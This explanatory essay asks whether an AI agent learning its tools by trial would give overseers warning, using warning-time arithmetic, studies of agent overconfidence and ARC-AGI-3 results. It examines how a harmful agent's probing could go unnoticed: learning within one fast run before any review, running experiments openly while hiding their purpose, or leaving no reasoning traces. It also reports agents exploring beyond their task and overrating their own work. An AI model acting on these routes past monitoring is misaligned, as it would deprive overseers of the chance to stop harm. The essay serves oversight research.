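# Whether an AI agent's need to learn its tools by trial would be visible to overseers

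## The argument that learning by trial gives warning

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it take actions such as searching files, sending messages, running code and changing database entries. Some writers on AI risk have suggested that an AI system with harmful aims would need practice before it could do serious damage, and that people watching it would notice the practice in time to step in. Whether this is true of agents that work through software depends on how they learn to use their tools and how much of that learning anyone sees.

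Suppose a company gives an agent access to its in-house records system and asks it to correct the addresses of several hundred suppliers. The system has a dozen commands with names like "find", "link" and "close", each with a one-line description. Nobody wrote down that "close" hides a record for ninety days and then deletes it; the staff learned that from one another. The agent has to find such things out. It looks up a supplier by name and gets an error. It tries a supplier number and gets a record. It changes one address and looks the record up again to check whether the change took effect or went into a queue for approval.

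Such actions are probes, which the agent takes at least partly to find out how the system responds. It is learning its interface, meaning the tools, commands, accounts and permissions through which it acts, and the responses they return. Badly documented interfaces are common. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) call underspecified tools opaque in *OpaqueToolsBench*, a set of tests in which agents must work with them. They trace the problem to two sources. Older systems often depend on knowledge that staff never wrote down, and other tools, such as search engines, behave in ways too complicated for even their makers to describe fully.

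### How an agent calls a tool, and what the logs hold

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text so far. To turn the model into an agent, a developer adds to that text a list of tools, with the name, description and accepted arguments of each. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, such as "find" with a supplier number, separate software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, and the cycle may repeat many times before the agent finishes.

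The model therefore has the error message from the failed lookup in its context when it makes its second attempt. This is in-context adaptation, in which the agent learns from the results of its own actions within a single run without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

The same cycle also makes the probe easy to record. The software that runs the agent handles every request and result, so it can save them all, along with any reasoning the model writes between calls. The records system will often keep its own log of the account, time and operation. How much of this is kept varies. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and found monitoring or traces clearly present in 37, partly present in 23 and unclear in 3. These counts cover only what people describe in public, and a company's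 actual deployment may log more or less.

The record of a run can include every action but no written reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports on 160 runs in which two models played small games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the foundation's default tests, so the analysts had to use a separate mode designed to get the model to describe what it was doing.

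### The five links

The argument that trial learning gives warning runs through five claims:

1. The agent starts with a knowledge gap. It has learned a great deal about what happens when other people act, and does not know what will happen when it acts itself through this interface.
2. Only trials after deployment can close the gap.
3. The trials leave traces.
4. Overseers, the people or automated systems that review the agent's activity and can stop it, recognise what the traces mean.
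5. Recognition comes early enough for them to act.

The warning depends on all of these conditions. If the company had bought a well-known accounting package, the agent might have seen the manual and thousands of forum posts in training, and could have started work with almost no probing. If the agent's developer had trained it on a copy of the records system, the probing would have happened months earlier, and different people, or nobody, would have seen it. Probes also give no warning if they aren't logged, if the person reading the log doesn't see what they mean, or if an overseer understands them only after the harm, when they can only help explain it.

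The argument needs all five of its claims to hold, so it is weaker than any one of them. For illustration, someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). A person can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If any claim is false, overseers lose this source of warning, but they may still catch a harmful agent some other way, for instance through tests before release.

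No single author seems to have made the whole argument about software tools. The version here combines claims from different writers, some of whom would reject its conclusion.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that practice in the real world is unavoidable. He holds that models get good at what they have the chance to practise. For most kinds of work, he says, the training text contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps themselves, and even a very efficient learner cannot learn from data that do not exist. He doubts that simulation can supply the missing data, because a simulator does not contain the preferences of the people whose reactions decide whether an action succeeds. He also considers the objection that an AI might learn very fast once it was out in the world, and replies that its designers could not judge such a learning method without varied real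 problems to test it on.

Reed, however, is asking how soon superintelligence could arrive, and he does not argue that anyone would notice an AI practicing. His examples, running a large company and winning the presidency, are also far larger in scale than a records system. A dozen database commands are more predictable than a market, and a developer can copy the database, so his case against simulation applies only in part.

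The opposite view appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. The supplement's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* grants that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, then lists ways thinking can substitute for experiments. A reasoner may notice that earlier observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or prepare for every likely outcome and skip the test. Engineers already do this when trials are expensive. They experiment constantly with software but spend a long time getting a space probe right before launch.

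For the records system, this point is strong wherever the agent can infer a command's behaviour from similar systems. It is much weaker for the ninety-day deletion, because a programmer chose that rule arbitrarily years ago and the agent can't work it out from the available evidence. However, an agent that doesn't need "close" can leave the command alone and never learn what it does. Gaps in the agent's knowledge matter only for the parts of the interface that its purpose requires.

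### Warning time

Even if an agent must learn by trial and overseers recognise the trials, they also need enough time to respond. Warning time is the interval between overseers recognising the trials and the agent becoming able to act effectively. It can begin no earlier than the agent's first probe, and it is useful only if it is longer than a response takes.

Write L for the learning period, from first probe to effective action; D for the delay from first probe to recognition; and R for the response. Then

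warning time = L − D,

and overseers can act in time only if L − D > R, or, put another way, if L > D + R. The learning period has to outlast the delay and the response together.

Suppose the agent in the records system has an aim that the company would want to stop, and needs forty probes before it can carry it out. If it works through a nightly batch and makes four probes a night, it will be ready after about ten days. An employee who reviews the logs works out what it is doing after three days, which gives the company about seven days of warning. Suspending the agent's account takes another day because a manager has to agree, so the company stops the agent about six days before it could act.

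In another arrangement the agent makes the same forty probes in a single run, one every fifteen seconds, and is ready after ten minutes. An automated monitor raises the alarm at minute six, sooner than any employee would. The engineer on call needs half an hour to read the alert, understand it and shut off the account. The warning time is therefore four minutes, and the account is shut off 26 minutes after the agent is ready. Faster recognition would not have solved this, because even an immediate alarm would have given only ten minutes of warning. Letting the monitor suspend the account by itself would help, since R would fall to seconds, but it would also interrupt agents that were doing nothing wrong.

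The two arrangements involve the same number of probes, but their pace differs by a factor of more than a thousand. Much of the argument's intuitive appeal comes from a slower kind of trial. In *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Nikita Sokolsky argues that an AI could not develop new physical technology from theory alone. It would need humans to carry out its experiments, a process Sokolsky estimates would take thirty years or more. That would give even slow reviewers and committees time to do their work. But a database call returns in seconds, so the need for trials does not guarantee that they will take long.

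The pace of learning also affects when overseers need to look. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that testing before deployment cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take. It concludes that people have to assess an agent's operations while they are under way. If an agent can go from first probe to effective action in one run, a reviewer who opens the log after the run will see the probing only after the agent has acted.

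A related debate concerns "warning shots", early and visible incidents that alert the world to a general problem with AI systems. It considers warnings over years of research and policy, but its structure is similar. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that recognising a problem does not solve it, and that warnings help less if much more capable systems follow soon after. It also gives reasons to expect fewer such incidents as systems grow more capable, whether or not anyone has made them safer. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", because an AI able to defeat humanity would not make clumsy mistakes. This assumes that an AI with great general ability would not fumble at first with an unfamiliar interface. Someone who accepts Reed's view of practice would reject that assumption,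 and the disagreement is about how much an able agent can know before it acts.

### Recording, recognition and danger

People discussing monitoring can easily confuse recording a probe, recognising it as a probe, and recognising it as dangerous. In the records system, the stored error from the failed lookup is only a recording. An employee who reads it and sees that the agent is finding out which searches its account may run has recognised the probe. To recognise danger, the employee would also have to see that the agent is learning this for a purpose the company would want to stop.

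Recognising learning by trial in an agent's logs takes work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* observes that an overseer can know that an agent called a tool without knowing who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result. Analysts at ARC Prize had complete logs but still had to write out the correct strategy for each game, have AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and check the findings by hand. The actions alone could mislead. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while holding a false theory of what its click did, and that theory then ruined its second level. An overseer who judged by the first level would have credited the model with knowledge it lacked and misjudged how near it was to acting effectively.

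In *AgentSpy* (2026), a study of how to make agents' behaviour observable, two assessors sorted the activities that agents had started without any connection to their tasks. In five tasks, the agent had begun to explore its execution environment, for example the directories around its workspace. The assessors could see from the record that the agent was exploring and that this went beyond what the developer had requested. Recognising the exploration did not settle whether it mattered, since looking around a workspace could have an innocent explanation.

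People can recognise that an AI is running trials, even help with them, and still miss the danger. In Sokolsky's own scenario, the AI spends decades persuading humanity to let it run complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards, and turns on people only when its preparations are complete. It runs the experiments openly and hides only their purpose. So although Sokolsky insists that an AI would need long trial and error, the scenario describes a future in which that process gives no useful warning.

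The argument matters only for an agent whose aims overseers would want to stop, but harmless agents have to learn their tools too. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes instructions for labelling agents' actions that treat probing as a normal part of competent work. An "exploratory" action may survey the environment, test a hypothesis that turns out to be wrong, or fail in a way that exposes a missing tool or an incompatible interface. Only repeated attempts along a route already ruled out, without any real change of approach, count as noise. Hallinan and colleagues try to improve this kind of learning, because agents that cannot learn an opaque tool by using it perform badly.

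An agent that only wants to correct addresses and an agent with a harmful aim may both begin with the same failed lookup. Overseers can use the failed lookup as a warning only if something else in the trace distinguishes the two agents, or if they adopt a rule that stops both and accept the interrupted work.

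## What an agent does not know about its own actions

An agent can learn a great deal from logs of people's work, but those people usually knew something that the logs leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) works out the consequences of this gap mathematically for models that learn to act by predicting records of expert behaviour.

### The prize and the frog

Their example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. Suppose a model trains on 100 records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The expert opens each box in about half the records and finds the prize every time. The model learns that the opened box holds the prize, which is a good rule for predicting the expert.

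Now the model has to choose a box itself, without being told where the prize is. It imitates the expert, who opened each box half the time, and happens to pick box 1. In its records, the prize was in box 1 every time the expert opened that box, so the model predicts success with certainty. It would have made the same prediction after picking box 2, but its actual chance of success is one half.

Write θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box opened. A model that treats its own choice like one of the expert's calculates

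P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a), summing over both values of θ.

For box 1 this gives (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, for which the usual notation is do(a):

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ).

This gives (1 × ½) + (0 × ½) = ½.

The formulas differ only in their last term. P(θ | a) is the probability that the prize is in a particular box, given which box the expert opened. The expert's choice is evidence because the location of the prize caused it. When the model chooses a box, the location plays no part in the choice, so the choice is not evidence and the probability should stay at P(θ), its value before anyone opened a box. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for the mistake of treating the model's own choice as evidence. The mistake arises because the records omit a confounder, a hidden factor that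 influences both the action and its result.

The command "close" in the records system could mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose the agent has read the logs of clerks who knew about the ninety-day deletion and closed only records that nobody would need again. The logs show no complaints afterwards, so closing a record looks harmless. The agent then closes records without knowing what the clerks knew, so it can infer little about its own results from their good ones.

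The mistake also affects how much an agent explores. In a second example, a model imitates an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds in which the model treats its own past plays as evidence, and three in which it treats them as interventions. When it treated them as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs it settled on a wrong machine. In one of those, it played machine 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds, although it won only five times in total. When it treated its plays as interventions, it tried more machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of every run.

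A single losing play shows how this happens. At the start, each machine has a 20 per cent chance of being the best. The model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the play as an expert's, the weight for machine 3 is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each of the other four is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 33 per cent, even though the play lost. If the model counts only the result as evidence, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. So a model that mistakes its own actions for an expert's can become more confident in an action by taking it, and will make fewer probes than it should, given how little it knows.

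A language-model agent is open to this confusion because its own requests and the tools' replies appear in the same text. Ortega and colleagues argue that the agent should treat the words it wrote as interventions and the words that came from outside as observations. They add that the distinction would hardly matter if the boxes were made of glass, because the model could see the prize and both formulas would give the same answer. An agent that can read a clear tool description, or gets an informative error message, is in nearly the same position. Suitable further training can also remove the error. The gap that Ortega and colleagues prove in principle may therefore be small in practice where the agent can observe what the expert knew, but it stays large where the evidence is ambiguous and the agent cannot get more.

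### Four kinds of missing knowledge

The table sorts the facts an agent needs into four kinds, because what remains hidden from the agent depends on the kind of fact. The examples, from the records system, are invented.

| What the agent may not know | Example | Can text supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| What a tool does in general | "Link" joins two supplier records | Yes, if someone has documented the tool |
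| Local facts such as permissions, versions and limits | This account can search only by number | Yes, but often only text found on site |
| How reliably this agent uses the tool | It copies one supplier number in fifty wrongly | Barely; it needs results from the agent's own use |
| How people or systems react | An address change puts payments on hold | Partly, for systems with readable rules; much less for people |

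A model that has read a tool's manual may not need to try the tool to learn how it generally works. The exceptions are the opaque tools that Hallinan and colleagues study.

Local facts are harder to learn in advance, because each organisation sets up its software differently and keeps changing it. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) compared models that had learned a business system's behaviour beforehand with agents that looked up its current rules as they worked. The models did well under familiar rules but got worse as the rules changed, while the agents that read the live configuration handled the changes better. These agents could get what they needed from text, but only once they were working in the system. The software can log that an agent opened a settings page, but this is much weaker evidence of missing knowledge than a string of failed commands, because a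 careful employee would also read the settings.

An agent can't learn from a manual how reliably it will use a tool. Most of the text its model learned from was written before the model existed, and later test reports give averages over other people's tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found little sign that models have a more direct way of knowing their own tendencies. On four sets of text questions, on topics such as flattery and gaming a measure of success, the most advanced models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than small models predicted theirs. Their predictions also matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. They seem to know how AI assistants in general behave, which a model can learn from text.

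Training an agent on the outcomes of its own attempts can help it predict whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent this way, and its confidence went from a nearly useless predictor of success to a moderately informative one. Brief experience with an environment may not be enough, however. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol how long a programming task would take them. Letting the models try out the working environment first did not consistently make their forecasts more accurate.

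Reactions to an agent's actions are the hardest effects for it to predict, even when only software is reacting. *World of Workflows* (2026) tested leading models on 234 tasks in a realistic business system with more than 4,000 rules and 55 active workflows, where one change to a database could trigger other, hidden changes. The models consistently failed to predict these further changes. In principle, an agent that could read and follow all the rules might work them out. People's reactions can't be worked out from rules in the same way. A company's written policy may state that a manager approves address changes, but the agent can't learn from it whether this manager will approve fifty at once or want to talk about them. The argument that an agent's trials would give overseers warning is strongest here, because the agent has to deal with a person, at a person's pace, and the person may notice.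 The argument still applies only to aims that depend on how someone reacts.

### How well models predict their own success

The gap in self-knowledge is the easiest to measure. Researchers ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, let it try, and compare its estimate with the result. The simplest measure is overconfidence, the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. Researchers can also check whether the model gives higher estimates to the tasks it goes on to solve. A model that answers "70 per cent" every time and succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks is not overconfident, but its estimates are useless for deciding which tasks need care.

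Early results were fairly hopeful. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained models to predict which questions they could answer. The models did well, though their stated probabilities became less accurate on new kinds of task. The questions had short answers, whereas an agent has to predict the result of a long chain of actions.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on that question. In the simplest, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

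Their next experiment tested whether models become more cautious after failing. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. An accepted contract earned a dollar if the program was correct and lost a dollar if it was wrong. The researchers built 512 of these sequences so that the model could solve half the tasks overall. The model could see earlier contracts and their results, but every model still predicted success more than half the time. Some became more cautious about accepting contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

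The third experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which the model had up to 70 tool calls to repair a fault in existing software and gave a new estimate after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

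Newer models have the same problem. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a separate copy of each model estimate the chance of success on 100 difficult software repairs. When estimating before the attempt, the copy could read the code but not run it. Across all the ways of asking, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed repairs were 70 per cent or higher, while only 11 per cent of those for successful repairs were below 30 per cent. Estimates made during the work fell for successful and failed repairs alike, and those of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 fell slightly further for the successful ones.

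Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked the same question about tasks that agents solve by typing commands into a computer. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading model with openly available weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. The table compares their results with those of Kaddour and colleagues. All the predictions were made before the attempt.

| Study | Model | Tasks | Predicted success | Actual success |
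|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repairs | 70% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 99% | 22% |
| | Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 64% | 27% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Command-line, easier set | 86% | 73% |
| | Tmax-9B | Command-line, easier set | 77% | 55% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line, easier set | 80% | 42% |
| | GLM-5.2 | Command-line, harder set | 77% | 62% |
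| | Tmax-9B | Command-line, harder set | 56% | 32% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line, harder set | 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident of the three command-line models. On the easier set, all three predicted that they would succeed roughly 80 per cent of the time, and GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident because its actual success rate came closest to that figure. On one task in the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

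The one clear case of an agent underrating its work also calls for caution. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch and then score their own work. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently scored itself too high. Opus 5 usually scored itself more than 10 points too low, but it averaged about 97 per cent in these tests, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. On one program where it did badly, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed scores of around 70, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

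These studies measure knowledge of an interface only indirectly, because a model that knows every tool can still fail a programming task that is hard. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) comes closer because it asked agents to predict how a simulator would rate computer hardware they had designed. Their predictions were usually too high. GPT-5.5 wrote a working program to forecast performance in 18 of 20 challenges, but its forecasts agreed only weakly with the simulator (median agreement +0.20). An agent can evidently build a detailed model of how something will respond to its actions and still predict the response incorrectly.

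### Why overconfidence produces errors and not tests

An agent with a gap in its knowledge will probe only if it acts as though the gap exists. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about contracts were roughly rational given their own estimates of success. The models took on work they would fail at because they expected to succeed. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects an action to work would skip testing it.

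Suppose a test costs k steps and reliably shows whether an action will go wrong, and a mistake costs c steps to repair. If the agent thinks the action will work with probability p, a test is worth making when

(1 − p) × c > k.

Suppose the agent is about to use "close" on a supplier's record. Testing the command on a dummy record first would take one step, and repairing a mistake would take ten, so a test is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent. The true chance is 40 per cent, but the agent estimates it at 5 per cent. It therefore expects a test to save only half a step of repair, and runs the command without testing it. With an accurate estimate, it would have expected to save four steps of repair and would have run the test.

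Making an agent more willing to test does not solve this if it chooses what to test by how unsure it feels. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied agents that keep a list of beliefs about a changing environment and can use a step to check one. An agent that checks only the beliefs it reports being unsure of can never catch the false ones it holds with confidence. In two small simulated worlds, agents built on GPT-4o mini that chose their checks by stated uncertainty ended with 30.3 per cent of their beliefs correct. Checking at regular intervals gave 30.7 per cent, so the agents' stated uncertainty did not help them choose. GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, but the limit on which false beliefs can be caught applies to any agent that chooses its checks this way.

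Agents can also fail to use information they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' working environments. In over 90 per cent of attempts at one set of tasks, the agents saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 per cent. The researchers conclude that agents look for the information they expect and seldom change course when they find something else. Some of the agents may have been avoiding what looked like cheating, which would make the result less striking. If the researchers are right, though, a log can show that an agent read a crucial fact about its interface even though the agent learned nothing from it.

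An overconfident agent still leaves traces, but of errors rather than tests. An agent testing a command picks a case where failure does no harm and checks the result, whereas an overconfident one uses the command on a real record and moves on to the next. If the command works, an overseer sees nothing unusual, and there has been no learning period to provide a warning. If it fails, the overseer may get an error message, but only after the agent has attempted the real action.

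For an agent with a harmful aim, that failure could reveal more to overseers than a test would, since a failed attempt at something forbidden is easier to interpret than a failed lookup. Barkan and colleagues argue that a failed step in a cyberattack can get the attack detected, so an agent that can't tell beforehand which steps will fail is less dangerous. They think such overconfidence limits some of the present risk, but warn that it could shrink quickly in future models.

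Errors are also not always visible. In *World of Workflows*, the models broke rules without any signal that they had done so. With "Close", too, nobody would get an error message before the deletion.

Under the labelling instructions in *Agent-Editing World Model*, a failed command can count as exploratory if it leads the agent to change its approach in an informed way. The label depends on what the agent does next, so an overseer who sees only the failure can't yet tell whether the agent has begun to learn its interface or has just made a mistake.

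How much probing to expect from future agents therefore depends on whether they get better at judging their own knowledge or only become more capable. An agent that judged its knowledge better would run more tests and make fewer mistakes, which would give overseers more to see before it acted. The comparison on the easier command-line tasks suggests that an agent can also become more capable while staying just as confident. Such an agent would make fewer mistakes without running more tests, so overseers would have less to see.

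## How many trials an agent needs

The records system example simply assumed that the agent needed forty probes. If an agent needs N probes and each takes time t, its learning period L is N × t. Most software responds within seconds, so the learning period is usually long only if N is large.

The number of trials an agent needs depends partly on how much it can learn from each result. A trial with two possible results can at best halve the number of remaining explanations. Suppose a command might follow any of 1,000 equally likely rules and returns only "success" or "failure". The agent then needs about ten well-chosen trials, since ten halvings reduce 1,000 possibilities to about one. An error message that lists the arguments the command accepts might rule out nearly all of the 1,000 at once. The agent may need more trials if it chooses them badly or misreads the results.

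### Learning to experiment from other people's records

Choosing good probes is a skill, and a model that learned from text has mostly read about other people's choices. Ortega and colleagues showed that copying experts can mislead a model when the records omit what the experts knew. However, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that a model trained only on passive data, meaning records of actions it did not choose, can still learn a strategy of intervening to find out what causes what, and can use it once it is able to act.

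These results are compatible because a model can copy either an expert's conclusions or an expert's method. Suppose a technician writes on a forum that her calendar stopped updating. She switched off her plug-ins one at a time, found that the calendar worked without the third, and switched it back on to confirm it was the cause. A model that copies her conclusion will blame the third plug-in on the next computer, where it may be harmless, but one that copies her method can find the faulty plug-in on a computer that nobody has written about. The model can learn the method from her post because she didn't know the answer when she began, so her choices didn't depend on knowledge missing from the post.

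Explanations in the data helped models learn such strategies, so the technician's post would be more useful if she gave her reason for each step. The paper shows that this kind of learning is possible in simplified environments, but not whether agents could manage it in practice elsewhere. According to the paper, models trained by acting should develop more robust strategies. Even so, an agent that doesn't know how an interface works may still have a reasonable method for finding out.

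### Counting actions in games without instructions

The games that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 played in ARC Prize's analysis come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the foundation released in March 2026 to measure how efficiently a player learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 135 games, 25 of them public. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The designers also left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

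Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Across all the games it tested, the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize counts only actions that reach the game, so a model can reason at length or run its own calculations between moves without adding to the count. ARC Prize calls this measure action efficiency, meaning how few actions a player needs to master an unfamiliar game. The count includes both exploration and the moves that carry out a plan. To estimate how many actions people use to explore, ARC Prize compares their best first attempts with the fewest moves that someone who already understood the game would need.

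The score for a completed level is

level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median for people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1 per cent. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize caps the score, so a model gains little by using far fewer actions than people. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones.

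These scores do not directly show how many trials an agent needs, because in its official tests ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median number of actions humans took on a level. With a baseline of 10, it would stop the model at about 50 actions, so the case with 100 actions could not occur. A model that finished on its last permitted action would score 4 per cent. An overall score below 1 per cent therefore mostly reflects unfinished levels, and does not show how many actions the model would eventually have needed.

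An agent that explores with little understanding can need many trials. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winning program in an earlier competition used 255,964 actions and completed 18 levels, or more than 14,000 actions for each level completed. The program was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture. In one game it clicked nearly 350 times without any result before it learned where to click.

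### From under 1 per cent to nearly full marks

Language models finished almost none of the benchmark at its release. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the paper. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At that time, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of ten human players.

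The recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 help explain why. ARC Prize found that the models often had the evidence they needed after very few actions. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus knew by step 4 which action turned the container and saw at step 6 that another applied the paint, but it never worked out that it needed to combine them. In another game, cn04, Opus had discovered by step 23 that it should rotate a piece and then place it, but it tried to make whole shapes overlap. By step 60 it was following false signs of progress.

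In the game ar25, Opus understood the mirrored movement by step 4 and cleared the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then began making up rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirror effect but kept suspecting it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any.

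More trials probably would not have helped either model much. In cd82, six steps were enough to show what the two important actions did, but Opus still scored zero. The number of trials needed to learn an interface therefore depends heavily on the agent, and a better reasoner can need far fewer on the same game.

Scores then rose quickly. The newsletter writer Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. He adds that if the trend on the chart continued, the benchmark would be saturated before the end of the year.

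| Date (2026) | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| May | Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own run, with reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| July | Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's context features | 99.9% |

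The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's July result on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning. But the article also notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it used the actual ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3.

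Witness also shows that familiarity strongly affects the number of trials an agent needs. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. An agent may need no trials for an interface that closely resembles others it has encountered, perhaps through practice before deployment, and still struggle with an unusual one.

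OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with the features OpenAI provides for managing long tasks, the latter at the "high" setting for reasoning effort. At the maximum setting with those features, Astra scored 98.6 per cent. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. At that rate, it would need about 19 actions on a level that takes a typical first-time player 40.

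Leading language models show a nearly all-or-nothing pattern. Once a model understands a game's mechanics, it generally finishes with about as few actions as people. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that an AI able to finish a game might still need substantially more exploration than a person, and that remains true of programs that search by brute force.

This result weakens the argument that learning by trial gives overseers warning. The argument is strongest for an agent that can master an interface only after a long period of trial and error, and ARC Prize found little of that among leading models. The change was also fast, so an overseer who estimated the learning period from the March scores would have had a badly outdated estimate by September.

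The comparison makes Astra look somewhat better than it should. The human baseline comes from ordinary people playing a game for the first time, and practised puzzle players might do better. Astra was also released months after the benchmark's format became public, so the doubt about Opus 5's training applies to it too. But even if training on similar puzzles helped, agents in ordinary work will also meet interfaces that resemble ones they have seen.

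Later results suggest the same. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released in December, says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the provider's features. It also says that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, and that the winning systems are open source and can run offline. If the report is right, efficient exploration no longer requires access to a leading company's model.

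### What an agent keeps between actions

Astra's two scores in September came from the same model running in different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game's state to the model and carries out its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps the notes it chooses to write but loses its hidden reasoning between actions. The provider's harness preserves that reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

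An agent that loses its conclusions can need several rounds of trials to learn the same thing. If the agent in the records system discovers that its account can search only by supplier number, and keeps that conclusion, it doesn't need to search by name again. If it keeps only a note that a search failed, it has to work out the reason again, and may repeat the failed search to do so.

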